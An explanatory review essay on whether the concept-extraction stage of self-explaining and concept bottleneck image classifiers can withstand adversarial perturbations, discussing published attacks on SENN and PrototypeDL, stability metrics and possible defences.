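# Can the concept-extraction stage of interpretable neural networks be made robust to adversarial perturbation?

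## Concept-based models and attacks on their explanations

A concept-based model is a neural network that computes its output in two stages. The first stage turns an input, usually an image, into a short list of scores for features a person can recognise, such as the colour of a bird's wing. The second stage computes the label from those scores. The scores also serve as an explanation, so a radiologist who receives a severity grade for a knee X-ray can see which findings went into it. Post hoc methods instead take an ordinary trained network and try to reconstruct why it gave its answer.

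Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to disrupt the output. Most research on these perturbations concerns wrong labels. A concept-based model also outputs an explanation, which can be attacked too. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed that the explanation can go badly wrong while the label stays the same.

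### From photograph to label

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained a two-stage network to identify bird species from photographs. Each photograph is a grid of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 268,000 numbers. The first stage, the concept encoder h, maps these numbers to 112 concept scores, each of which converts to a probability. For example, it might give a bird 0.96 for "black wing" and 0.04 for "curved beak" (the figures are invented). The second stage, the head, receives only the 112 scores and is a single linear layer in this network. It computes a weighted sum of the scores for each of 200 species, and the species with the highest sum becomes the label.

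The explanation consists of the concept scores and their coefficients. A person can read it, and can also overwrite a score that looks wrong and let the head recompute the label. When Koh and colleagues simulated this on knee X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the root mean square error of the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

The coefficients need not be fixed. In the more general form that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed, they depend on the input as well:

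f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here x is the input, hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i, θᵢ(x) is its coefficient, and k is small enough for a person to take in the whole list.

### Where the concepts come from

Without a predefined list of concepts, a network can learn its own. The self-explaining neural network (SENN) of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trains h as the first half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. A penalty for poor reconstruction keeps relevant information in the concepts, and a sparsity penalty favours descriptions that use few of them. Neither penalty names the concepts, so users must infer what each one represents from the few training images that score highest on it. In one digit example, the top images for a concept are mostly 7s and seem to share a diagonal stroke. A second network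 computes the coefficients for each input, and a training penalty keeps them stable relative to the concepts.

Prototype networks use similarity to known cases as their concepts. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design now known as PrototypeDL. Its encoder compresses an image of a handwritten digit to 40 numbers, and a prototype layer computes the squared distance from this code to each of 15 learned prototypes. The concept encoder h includes both steps, so the "concept scores" are distances, which the head weights with coefficients that are fixed after training. A decoder turns each prototype back into a picture, so a user can see that the input is close to, say, a typical 3. Test accuracy was 99.22%, against 99.23% for a plain convolutional network of similar complexity.

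The decoder failed to draw realistic prototypes for natural photographs, and a whole bird is a coarse unit of comparison. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which compares parts of images. Its convolutional layers turn a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. For each prototype, the network finds the closest grid cell, at distance d, and converts d into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + c)), where c is a small constant. The score rises as d shrinks. A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 against one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. Each species has ten prototypes. Training replaces each one with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same species, so the user sees part of an actual photograph and no decoder is needed.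 *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) lists applications of part-prototype models to X-rays, MRI scans, mammograms and CT scans.

In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), designed by Koh and colleagues, people supply the concepts and label the training images with them. Sequential training first fits h to the concept labels, then fits the head to the scores that h produces. Independent training is a variant that fits the head to the true concept labels instead. Joint training fits both stages at once, minimising the error on the final label plus λ times the error on the concepts. On birds, the species error was 19.9% with joint training, 24.3% with sequential training, and 17.5% for an ordinary network with no concept labels.

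Joint training predicts the label more accurately because the label error also shapes the concept scores, but this can make a score a less accurate measure of the concept it is named after. Koh and colleagues saw this on knee X-rays when they set λ to 0.01. Giving the head the true concept values instead of the predicted ones made its grades slightly less accurate.

### Budgets, attacks and defences

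An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x, and the perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ under a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many pixels change. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, an L∞ budget of 0.3, which Zheng and colleagues used, lets all 784 pixels shift by 0.3, giving an L2 norm of up to 8.4. An L2 budget of 0.3 would let all the pixels shift by only about 0.01 each. Budgets therefore cannot be compared directly across different norms or pixel scales.

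Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search within a budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. The attacker picks an objective J to maximise, for example the error on the label, and computes its gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to increase J. Every pixel then takes a small step α in that direction, a projection Π pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and the cycle repeats:

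xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇J(xᵗ)) )

Computing the gradient requires knowing the network's structure and weights, so the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) assumes an attacker who has both.

If PGD finds a perturbation, that proves a weakness, but if it finds nothing, a better search might still succeed. Mądry and colleagues offered some reassurance when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final errors clustered tightly, with no outliers. But those runs maximised the error on the label. An attack on concepts has a different objective and must meet an extra condition, so its results may not cluster in the same way.

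Adversarial training is the matching defence. At each training step the procedure attacks the current network, then updates the weights to give the correct output on the attacked inputs:

minimise over the weights: the average over the data of [ max over allowed δ of the error at x + δ ]

The attack has to run again each time the weights change, because old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues reached over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks they tried, and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

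The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between the change in its output and the change in its input. If h has constant L, then ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs. With L = 2, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the concept vector by at most 0.2, whether or not an attack has found that perturbation. A local Lipschitz constant gives the same bound only for inputs near a given one.

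### Concept attacks and label attacks

Zheng and colleagues define an attack on the explanation by conditions on the perturbed input x + δ. With E(x) for the explanation of x, they are:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  f(x + δ) = f(x),  E(x + δ) ≠ E(x)

A concept attack is a perturbation within the budget that changes the explanation but not the predicted label. A label attack stays within the same budget but changes the predicted label, so that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x). *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) makes the usual distinction between targeted label attacks, which aim at one specific wrong label, and untargeted ones, which accept any wrong label. Concept attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. The attacker may want a 9 to have the concept scores of a 2, or may only want the scores to be wrong. Poisoning is a different threat, in which the attacker corrupts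 the training data. *CAT* (2024) does this by planting a trigger pattern in a CBM's concept labels.

Taken literally, the last condition is very weak, because almost any perturbation changes some score slightly. Zheng and colleagues looked for a "clearly significant change" and left the threshold to the experimenter. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) count a bird concept as erased when its probability falls below 0.5. They also study attacks that introduce absent concepts, and attacks that do both at once. Comparisons of success rates across papers should therefore state how each paper defines success.

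Papers also use different terms for these attacks. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), which studies classifiers that use concepts to recognise classes absent from their training data, calls the concept attack defined above a "class-preserving concept attack". It adds that an attacker has a reason to keep the label fixed, because a fall in correct predictions may set off a security warning. The "concept-level attacks" in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026), however, manipulate concepts to cause misclassification, so they are label attacks. Nauta and Seifert have a term for the defender's goal, "continuity", which means that a slightly perturbed input receives the same explanation whenever it receives the same class. They also want continuity when there is no attacker, because images from different sources differ slightly anyway.

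In a CBM, the label depends on the image only through the concept scores, so a label attack has to change those scores enough to change the head's prediction. A concept attack changes the scores, possibly by a large amount, while leaving the prediction the same. Accuracy under attack, the usual measure of robustness, therefore doesn't detect concept attacks.

### A wrong finding under a right grade

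Sinha and colleagues illustrate the harm with a knee X-ray. The network grades the severity of osteoarthritis on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, and one of its concepts is "osteophytes femur lateral", the amount of bone spur on the outer side of the lower thigh bone. The attacker makes this score very high without changing the grade or visibly altering the image. A doctor who trusts the explanation may prescribe expensive drugs or even surgery for spurs that do not exist.

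This scenario is hypothetical, but it follows from how the designers of CBMs expect people to use them. The doctor is supposed to read the concepts, and a correct grade gives her no reason to doubt them. She can correct scores, but if the attack raised one and lowered another so that the grade stayed the same, and she notices only the first, her correction could make the grade wrong.

### The recurring datasets

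MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits, and most of the early experiments use it because it is small. It has no concept labels, so Sinha and colleagues added twelve. Ten of them record which digit the image shows, and the other two record whether the digit's printed form has a straight or a curved line. If an attack changes one of the ten digit concepts but leaves the digit label unchanged, the two contradict each other, which makes the attack easy to notice.

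CUB-200-2011 contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers without special knowledge of birds labeled the photographs for 312 attributes, but the labels were noisy. Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote within each species (if more than half of the crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all crows get that label) and kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. Every bird of a species therefore has the same ground-truth concept labels, even if it is a juvenile or its wing is out of view.

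The knee X-rays come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have the disease or are at risk of it. Koh and colleagues' version has 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients, with ten concepts describing bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone. Each knee has its own concept labels. Two radiologists read each image for the overall grade and for joint space, with a procedure for settling disagreements, but only one reader assessed the other concepts. Sinha and colleagues class this dataset as high risk and the other two as low risk, and it is the only one of the three where a false concept could plausibly hurt somebody.

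### The question of 2019

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the design of self-explaining models is enough to make their explanations robust. They attacked SENN and PrototypeDL on MNIST, found perturbations that changed the concepts in both models without changing the predicted label, and concluded that it is not. They attributed this to both designs using stable coefficients but placing no robustness requirement on h, the stage that produces the concepts. They suggested two ways to make h robust but tested neither.

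One possible defence is adversarial training in the style of Mądry and colleagues, with attacks on concepts instead of labels. For a CBM, the procedure is fairly clear. Training searches for the δ that moves h(x + δ) furthest from the true concept labels, then teaches h to predict the correct concepts despite it. SENN and the prototype networks have no concept labels, so the natural target is the network's own score on the clean image, but that score changes during training.

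The other was a local Lipschitz condition on h, which requires that ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ for x near each input x₀. This would cover even attacks that nobody has thought of, if L can be computed reliably. Ordinary neural networks already meet the condition for some L, so it is useful only when L is small. An encoder that returns the same scores for every image has L = 0, but its concepts can't distinguish one bird from another. It is hard to lower L and still keep concepts that can.

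## Why stable coefficients do not give stable explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed SENN to give explicit, faithful and stable explanations. Explicitness means that a person can understand the explanation immediately. Faithfulness means that a coefficient reflects how much its concept matters to the output. They tested this by setting coefficients to zero and comparing the fall in the predicted probability with the size of the coefficient. Stability means that similar inputs get similar explanations. Their mathematical definition of stability replaced "similar explanations" with similar coefficients and "similar inputs" with similar concepts. There are reasons for both substitutions, but together they leave the concept encoder h unconstrained.

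### The stability condition

SENN starts from linear regression, which multiplies each measurement by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. This model is interpretable because each coefficient is the amount the output changes per unit of one measurement, and the terms do not interact. SENN replaces the measurements with concepts hᵢ(x) and lets the coefficients θᵢ(x) vary with the input, so f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x).

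This formula alone does not make a model interpretable. If θ can be any neural network, the sum is nearly as flexible as an ordinary deep network, and two photographs that look the same could get entirely different coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added five conditions, P1 to P5. P1 and P2 restrict how the terms combine, and plain addition meets both. P4 asks for interpretable concepts and P5 for a small number of them. P3 is the stability condition, and it requires θ to be "locally difference bounded" by h. Around every input x₀ there must be a radius r and a number L such that

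‖x − x₀‖ < r implies ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

Both r and L may differ from one input to the next.

The right-hand side measures change in the concepts, not the pixels. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose this because people are meant to read the model as linear in its concepts, so "nearby" should mean nearby in concepts. They also thought pixels were a poor unit of explanation for images, because pixel-based explanations are noisy and react to artifacts that nobody can see. P3 is also useful because it requires neighbouring inputs with identical concept scores to have identical coefficients, so the network cannot use θ to pass extra information about the image into the label.

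Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument for measuring stability against something inside the network. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, they trained a small network on a toy problem and perturbed its inputs without changing the predicted class. Some perturbed points had internal representations far from the original point's and close to those of the other class. They argued that the explanation should change in such cases, because the network has reached the same answer through a different computation.

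This is a good argument that the explanation tracks the network, but it doesn't help against a concept attack. The network did compute and use the false scores, so the explanation is faithful even though the doctor reads about bone spurs her patient doesn't have.

### The training penalty

P3 is hard to impose directly, so SENN's training uses a proxy. Suppose for a moment that the coefficients are constants. Then f is a linear function of the concept vector, its gradient with respect to that vector is θ, and the chain rule gives

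∇ₓf = θᵀJ_h

where J_h, the Jacobian of h, is the table of derivatives of every concept score with respect to every pixel. If the coefficients vary with the input, the two sides can differ. Training adds the size of the difference to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ:

penalty = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

Since J_h appears in this formula, the penalty may seem to restrain h as well. The product rule shows that it has no such effect. Differentiating the sum that defines f gives

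∇ₓf = Σᵢ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

The first sum is exactly θᵀJ_h, so the subtraction removes it and leaves

penalty = ‖Σᵢ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)‖

All the derivatives of h cancel, so if θ is constant, the penalty is zero for any encoder, even one whose scores swing from 0 to 1 when a single pixel changes slightly. *C-SENN* (2022), a later variant of SENN, correctly describes the penalty as making θ(x) robust to small changes in the concepts.

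The penalty does not quite enforce P3 either, because the terms in the sum can cancel. If two concepts both score 0.5, one coefficient can rise as fast as the other falls while the penalty stays at zero.

The classification error, the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty don't penalize unstable concept scores either. These remaining terms of the training loss depend on h only at the training images, and none of them compares the concept scores of an image with those of a slightly perturbed copy.

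This seems to have gone unnoticed at first. NeurIPS (2018), which accepted the paper, published three reviews of it, and none of the reviewers asked whether h was stable. One doubted that the learned concepts would be any easier to interpret than the raw input, and complained that the bound on θ covers only a very small region around each input.

### A stability score that ignores the concepts

To measure stability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turned P3 into a ratio and searched for its largest value near each input:

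L̂(x) = max over x* within ε of x of ‖θ(x*) − θ(x)‖ / ‖h(x*) − h(x)‖

A low L̂ counts as stable. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), a companion paper by the same two researchers, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. For SENN, the measure divides by the change in the concepts instead. The numerator is also too narrow. It includes only the change in θ, although the SENN paper defines an explanation as the set of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)).

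Zheng and colleagues noticed that PrototypeDL gets a perfect score of zero however much its prototype distances change. Its coefficients don't change after training, so the numerator is zero for every image. Any CBM with a linear head also scores zero, for the same reason.

A small example shows how bad the explanation can get while the score stays perfect. Suppose a model grades knees from two concepts, "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space", each with a fixed coefficient of 1 (the model and its numbers are invented). An attacker changes the concept scores from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9):

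before: 1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1 = 1.0

after: 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.0

The output is the same. The coefficients have not changed either, so the training penalty and L̂ (0/1.13) are both zero. But the explanation now attributes nearly all of the grade to the joint space, whereas before the attack it attributed nearly all of it to bone spurs.

When the coefficients depend on the input, the ratio of coefficient change to concept change also depends on its denominator. If a perturbation moves the coefficients by 0.1 and the concepts by 0.2, the ratio is 0.5. If a second network has an encoder that reacts five times as strongly, and its coefficients still move by 0.1, the concepts move by 1.0 and the ratio drops to 0.1. The second network therefore gets a better score even though its explanation is less stable. Taking the maximum over all perturbations doesn't fix this, because the ratio is largest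 where the coefficients move a lot and the concepts hardly move, so the search leads away from concept attacks.

The ratio also depends on the scale of the concept scores, which is arbitrary in a learned encoder. Multiplying every concept score by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves f unchanged, but L̂ falls by a factor of 100.

A better measure would count everything the user sees and would not divide by anything the attacker can inflate. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of such measures, define an explanation as the information that the model gives to the user, which in a concept-based model includes the concept scores. For the change itself there is max-sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined as the largest change in the explanation within a given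 radius of the input:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

If E contains both the concepts and the coefficients, the knee attack scores 1.13, whereas L̂ was zero. If E contains only the coefficients θ, PrototypeDL again gets a perfect score of zero. The repair therefore requires including the concepts in E as well as removing the denominator.

A weakness of max-sensitivity is that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues therefore used max-sensitivity alongside infidelity, which measures how well an explanation predicts changes in the output under larger perturbations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both measures as standard. An encoder needs a similar check, and for a CBM the obvious one is concept accuracy on clean images.

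The ratio is still used. Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025), in *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, trained a SENN to decide which base stations a phone connects to. They state the ratio with the output f in the numerator instead of θ. With a learned encoder, that version would be low for any perturbation that changed the concepts but not the output. But in their network the concepts are the 13 raw inputs, so h(x) = x and an attacker has no encoder to exploit. They chose this design partly to avoid explanations built on dubious learned concepts. It works because each input, unlike a pixel, is already a meaningful quantity, such as a signal strength.

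### How SENN did on its own tests

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested the penalty on a breast-cancer dataset and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. They found a trade-off between stability and accuracy as they varied λ, although the penalty often improved accuracy too. On MNIST, accuracy fell slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at the strongest setting. They also compared the explanations for two people in COMPAS whose records differ only in whether the person is African American. The two explanations agreed better when training had included the penalty.

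They then compared SENN with post hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP, and SENN had much lower values of L̂ on MNIST and several small tabular datasets. A poster by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reports 0.01 for SENN and between 0.91 and 6.23 for six other methods on one handwritten 7.

How much we can learn about concepts from this depends on the dataset. On COMPAS and the tabular data, h(x) = x, so the concepts are the inputs and the denominator is the ordinary change in the input. These results are decent evidence that the penalty stabilises θ, but they aren't evidence about learned encoders, because no encoder was learned. SENN was designed to get its flexibility mainly from θ so that h could be trivial, which may be why the SENN paper focuses on the stability of θ and not of h.

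On MNIST the encoder is learned, and the comparison is much weaker. The formula on the poster divides by the change in concepts for SENN but by the change in pixels for the other methods, so 0.01 and 0.91 are in different units. A supplementary figure in the paper divides by the change in pixels for every method, but SENN's explanation still consists of θ alone. The figure also uses random Gaussian noise, which is a far weaker test than a deliberate attack.

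Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could use gradients to find SENN's worst case, but had to search for the other methods' worst cases by trial and error, with 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the rest. The post hoc methods are therefore probably less stable in the worst case than reported. SENN's coefficients may well be more stable than theirs, but these tests did not measure the stability of SENN's concepts.

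### What would be enough

A guarantee for the whole explanation has to cover both parts of it. Let E(x) be the concept scores and coefficients together. The change in the pair is at most the sum of the two changes:

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ + ‖θ(x + δ) − θ(x)‖

P3 limits the second term to L times the first, so

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖

P3 can take the argument no further. If the concepts can move a long way, so can the explanation, and so can the coefficients, which P3 holds steady only relative to the concepts. The missing piece is a limit on h. If h has Lipschitz constant K and the perturbation is no longer than ε, then

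‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ ≤ (1 + L)Kε

With L = 0.5, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, the explanation can change by at most 0.3. With K = 200 the limit is 30, which is useless for scores between 0 and 1. In PrototypeDL, or a CBM with a linear head, L is zero and the limit is Kε, so the guarantee depends entirely on the encoder. In SENN, L also has to hold across the whole perturbation budget ε, but P3 guarantees it only within some radius r, which may be smaller than ε.

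Agarwal and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for post hoc explanations. An explanation's instability relative to the input is at most its instability relative to a hidden layer, multiplied by that layer's Lipschitz constant and another factor. They tested the bound on a network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It held for all seven explanation methods they tried, but on average it was 233% higher than the instability they measured, so a bound like this can overestimate instability considerably for a particular network.

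The limit (1 + L)Kε cannot be tightened in general, however, because some models reach it exactly. With a single input number x, one concept h(x) = Kx and a coefficient θ(x) = Lh(x), a perturbation of size ε moves the concept by Kε and the coefficient by LKε, and the two changes add up to the limit. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that some models exactly reach a similar limit, also a product of two Lipschitz constants.

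The distance between images limits how small K can be. If a concept should score 1 on one image and 0 on another at distance D, then K must be at least 1/D. At that minimum, a perturbation of length ε moves the score by at most ε/D, so the score stays on the right side of 0.5 as long as ε is less than D/2. Robust concepts are therefore possible in principle when images that differ in a concept are more than 2ε apart. Finding an encoder with K close to the minimum is a separate problem. One approach is to limit K through the network's design. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) uses 1-Lipschitz networks, and almost all the post hoc methods tested there gave more consistent explanations for them.

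### The room left to an attacker

Accuracy under attack may not reveal the big changes in the concepts that a large K allows, because many concept vectors share one label. In the knee example, every pair of scores that adds up to 1 gives the same output. With k concepts, fixed coefficients and a single output, the attacker can move the concepts in k − 1 independent directions without changing the output.

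Classifiers let the concepts change even more, because the label depends only on which class has the highest score. The network in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* has a linear head that maps 312 concept scores to 15 bird species scores, so at least 297 independent directions in concept space leave every species score unchanged. The bird network of Koh and colleagues has 112 concepts and 200 species, so it may have no such directions. Even there, an attacker can change the concepts in any way that keeps the same species scoring highest. SPECTRA, a defence whose stability loss acts on the head's weights, increases how far the concepts must change before the label does. This protects the label but lets an attacker change the concepts more without affecting it.

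The attacker controls the pixels and has to reach these concept vectors through h. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ moves the concepts by J_hδ. The SENN that Zheng and colleagues attacked has 12 concepts and 784 pixels, so unless the gradients of the concepts are linearly dependent, every small movement of the 12 scores corresponds to some perturbation of the pixels. The steeper h is in the required direction, the less the attacker has to change the image. SENN's training does not limit how steep h is, and when Zheng and colleagues ran their attack, the concepts moved a long way while the coefficients generally stayed where they were.

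## Attack experiments on self-explaining networks

Zheng and colleagues wrote one attack for SENN and another for PrototypeDL, and ran both on MNIST digits using PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.3. The SENN attack pushes an image's concept scores toward those of a specific image of another digit. The PrototypeDL attack has no target image and only makes the prototype distances inconsistent with the label.

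### Giving a 9 the concepts of a 2

The SENN had 12 concepts, and Zheng and colleagues trained it with code from its designers. The attacker starts with an image x of digit y and picks a target image xₜ of a different digit. PGD then searches within the budget for the image x* that solves

minimise ‖h(x*) − h(xₜ)‖₂ + λ · L_y(f(x*), y)

The first term is the distance between the concept scores of the attacked image and those of the target. L_y is the classification loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in y, so the second term discourages perturbations that might change the label. In the main example, x is a 9 and xₜ is a 2. The attacked image still looks like a 9, but its concept scores are close to those of the 2.

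To see how well this worked across the test set, they computed three distances for each image:

- The in-class distance runs from the image's concept scores to the nearest scores of another image of the same digit.
- The out-class distance runs to the nearest scores of an image of a different digit.
- The adversarial out-class distance is the smallest distance to a different digit's scores that the attack can reach without changing the predicted label.

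On clean images, the in-class distance was much smaller than the out-class distance, but the adversarial out-class distance was even smaller than the in-class distance. An attacked 9's concept scores were typically closer to those of some other digit than a clean 9's scores were to those of any other 9.

If anything, the comparison understates SENN's vulnerability. Zheng and colleagues searched the whole test set for the nearest clean images but tried only 100 random targets for the attack, and more targets could only have reduced the adversarial distance. However, they recorded the minimum distance, which reflects the easiest target, so we can't tell from this result whether an attacker could obtain the concepts of any digit they chose. They also don't give a success rate.

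They had expected the coefficients θ to change to values the network would produce for a 2. Instead, θ generally changed little, and they did not explain why. One possible reason is that, in SENN, a separate network computes θ directly from the pixels rather than from the concept scores. The first term of the attack contains only h, and θ enters only through the label penalty, which favours coefficients that still produce a 9. The stability condition P3 doesn't force θ to change with the concepts either, because it sets only an upper limit on how far θ moves.

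If this is right, the network weighted the concepts of a 2 with the coefficients of a 9 and still output 9, so much of the information about the digit must reach the label through the coefficients, θ. This is plausible because there are more coefficients than concepts. In the MNIST design of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, each concept has ten coefficients, one per digit, so a network with 12 concept scores has 120 coefficients. An attacker can change the concepts more freely when the label depends less on them.

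### A 2 explained by its likeness to a 0

PrototypeDL's coefficients are constant, which does nothing to stop its prototype distances from changing. Zheng and colleagues trained a version with 15 prototypes, at least one for each digit. Let hⱼ(x) be the distance from image x to prototype j. They defined an overall distance from x to digit y:

D(x, y) = √( average of hⱼ(x)² over the prototypes of y )

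R(x, y) is the same quantity for all the prototypes that do not belong to y. The attack solves

maximise D(x*, y) − λR(x*, y) − ξL_y(f(x*), y) − α‖h(x*)‖₂

The first two terms move the image away from its own digit's prototypes and towards the others. The third keeps the label from changing, and the last keeps the distances from growing large overall. Zheng and colleagues added the last term because the adversarial images it produced were better on inspection.

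They printed all 15 distances for five digits. These are some of the values for a 2:

| Prototype | Distance before attack | Distance after attack |
|---|---|---|
| a 2 | 0.23 | 1.29 |
| another 2 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| a 0 | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| another 0 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
| a 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| a 9 | 1.49 | 1.08 |

Before the attack, the two prototypes closest to the image are 2s. Afterwards the closest is a 0, followed by a 1 and a 9, and the closer of the two 2s is fourth. The network still classifies the image as a 2 because its head uses a weighted sum of all 15 distances, not just the smallest. Zheng and colleagues point out that this produces an odd explanation, in which the image is a 2 because it resembles a 0.

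The attacked image does not resemble a 0 very much, though. Its overall distance D to the 0s fell only from 1.30 to 1.11, while its distance to the 2s rose from 0.29 to 1.21. All 15 distances now lie between 0.94 and 1.63, compared with 0.23 to 2.34 before the attack. So the attack mostly destroyed the likeness to a 2, without creating a convincing likeness to anything else. Someone might well become suspicious on seeing the whole list, but not on seeing only the best match.

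Zheng and colleagues write that the attacked images are closest to incorrect prototypes. In their table, this is true for four of the five digits, but the attacked 7 is still closest to a prototype of a 7, at a distance of 0.95.

Nearly all clean test images were closer to their own digit's prototypes than to any other digit's. After the attack, the distances to own-digit and other-digit prototypes had almost the same distribution. This is a large change, but we can't infer from it how many images ended up closer to a wrong digit's prototypes. It could be only about half.

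### How far the digit results reach

These attacks show that the design of the two models does not make their explanations robust. They are much weaker evidence of how easy such attacks are in general, because both networks are small, the only images are handwritten digits, and neither network has a defence against the attacks. Zheng and colleagues also didn't show the explanations to any users, so the claim that people would find them confusing is their own judgement.

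The perturbation budget is also large. Digits remain readable when every pixel can shift by 30% of its range, but many photographs and X-rays would look obviously altered. For SENN, Zheng and colleagues don't say whether their ε of 0.3 is measured on the original pixel scale or in normalised units. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola normalised their MNIST images, and 0.3 in normalised units is only about 9% of the original range. Zheng and colleagues tried no smaller budget.

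SENN's explanations may not have made much sense even before the attack. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about a student project that reimplemented SENN from scratch, reports that sensible explanations were hard to find even for clean images. It also says that the public SENN code seemed to have a major bug, but doesn't describe it. Zheng and colleagues thank Alvarez-Melis for sharing code with them, and I would not assume that their code had the same problem.

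Günther, Höhn and Schnuck, in *Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, repeated the three-distance test on SENN with a smaller budget of 0.2. The adversarial out-class distance was similar to the in-class distance, whereas in the earlier test it had been smaller, so the attack still worked but less strongly. They then trained a different encoder to place images of the same digit close together and images of different digits far apart, adding the local Lipschitz term that Zheng and colleagues had suggested. With this encoder, the adversarial out-class distance stayed well above the in-class distance, and accuracy was similar.

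This is encouraging, but they changed several things at once and published the distances only as plots. Their training also directly shrinks the in-class distance, which makes the test easier to pass. If all 9s get nearly the same concept scores, the scores are stable but explain little beyond that the image is a 9.

### Malware images whose concepts barely moved

A more recent experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2026), Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues trained a SENN with eight concepts to detect malware in the firmware of internet-connected devices. They arranged the first 1,024 bytes of each program as a 32 by 32 grey-scale image. The network classifies each image as benign software, malware or "hackware" (security tools that antivirus programs may flag).

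The experiments used three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes ten smaller steps, and MI-FGSM also takes ten but adds momentum from earlier gradients. The largest perturbation allowed was 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, or 1.6% of the range.

Accuracy fell from 99.38% to about 10% under FGSM and about 3% under the other two attacks. Georgiades and colleagues measured how much the explanations changed using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Under PGD at the largest perturbation budget, the similarity between clean and attacked inputs was 0.978 for the concepts, 0.992 for the coefficients and 0.957 for their products. They concluded that the attacks mainly affect how the network combines the concepts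 and leave the concepts largely intact.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. The network multiplies the concepts by their coefficients and adds the results. An attack on the pixels cannot alter this arithmetic, so the label can change only if the concepts or the coefficients change. The experiment shows that small changes in them were enough to change the label.

It is also hard to judge how small the changes were. Suppose, for example, that all eight concepts score 0.9 and an attack lowers one of them to 0.4. A user would see that concept disappear, yet the cosine similarity would be 0.98, close to the 0.978 that Georgiades and colleagues measured. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in a vector's length, and the Euclidean distances they measured separately grew with the budget. They don't report the similarity between clean benign programs and clean malware, so there is no baseline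 for 0.978. Zheng and colleagues had such a baseline in their in-class and out-class distances.

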